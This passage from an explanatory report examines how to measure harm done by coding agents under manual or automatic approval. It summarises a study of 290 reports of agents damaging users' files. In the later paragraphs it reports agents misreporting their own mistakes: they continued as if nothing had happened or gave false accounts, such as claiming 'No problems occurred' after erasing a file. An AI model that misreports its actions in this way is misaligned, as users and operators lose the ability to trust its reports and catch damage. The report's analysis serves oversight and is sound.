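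People also chose their own mode. If some followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions may have involved more live databases, and an agent can't do severity 7 damage without reaching one. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so other customers' results could differ.

Another uncertainty is that a model graded the sessions, and its errors could favour either mode. A user in a manual session may have approved the harmful command. If the model counted that approval as an explicit request, it would have left the session out of the 6.3%, and manual approval would look safer than it was. If the model's input showed which mode each session used, its grades might also have been biased towards finding harm in one of them.

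An operator with enough sessions can avoid most of these problems by assigning the mode at random and grading a sample of all sessions, flagged or not. For the riskiest live systems, where random assignment might be unacceptable, the operator can at least compare sessions involving the same kind of work on the same kind of system.

### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints are another source of data on outcomes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports about coding agents and users' files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. It classes 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

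User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, so at least six involved both. The researchers also found failures by the model in 168 reports and by the software around it in 218, and many reports involved several causes.

People write reports when something surprising or infuriating happens, and most of these 290 came from GitHub, where software developers discuss bugs. The 36% attributed to poor review (105 reports) therefore can't be taken as its share of all the damage agents do. Nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many reviewers stopped an action that would otherwise have led to a report. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show that Codex is safer.

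The reports are more useful for deciding what to record. Where the researchers could tell whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% were still unaware when someone else reported it. An operator who waits for complaints will miss that last group. The damage was permanent in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell, so a log should distinguish restored files from permanently lost ones.

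Agents did not reliably report their own mistakes. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. This is another reason to take outcomes from records the agent can't edit.

The researchers built a filesystem that makes this easier. It holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows both the user and the agent which files each command changed. In tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. An operator who recorded these corrections could count near misses and reversals even for agents that never ask for approval.
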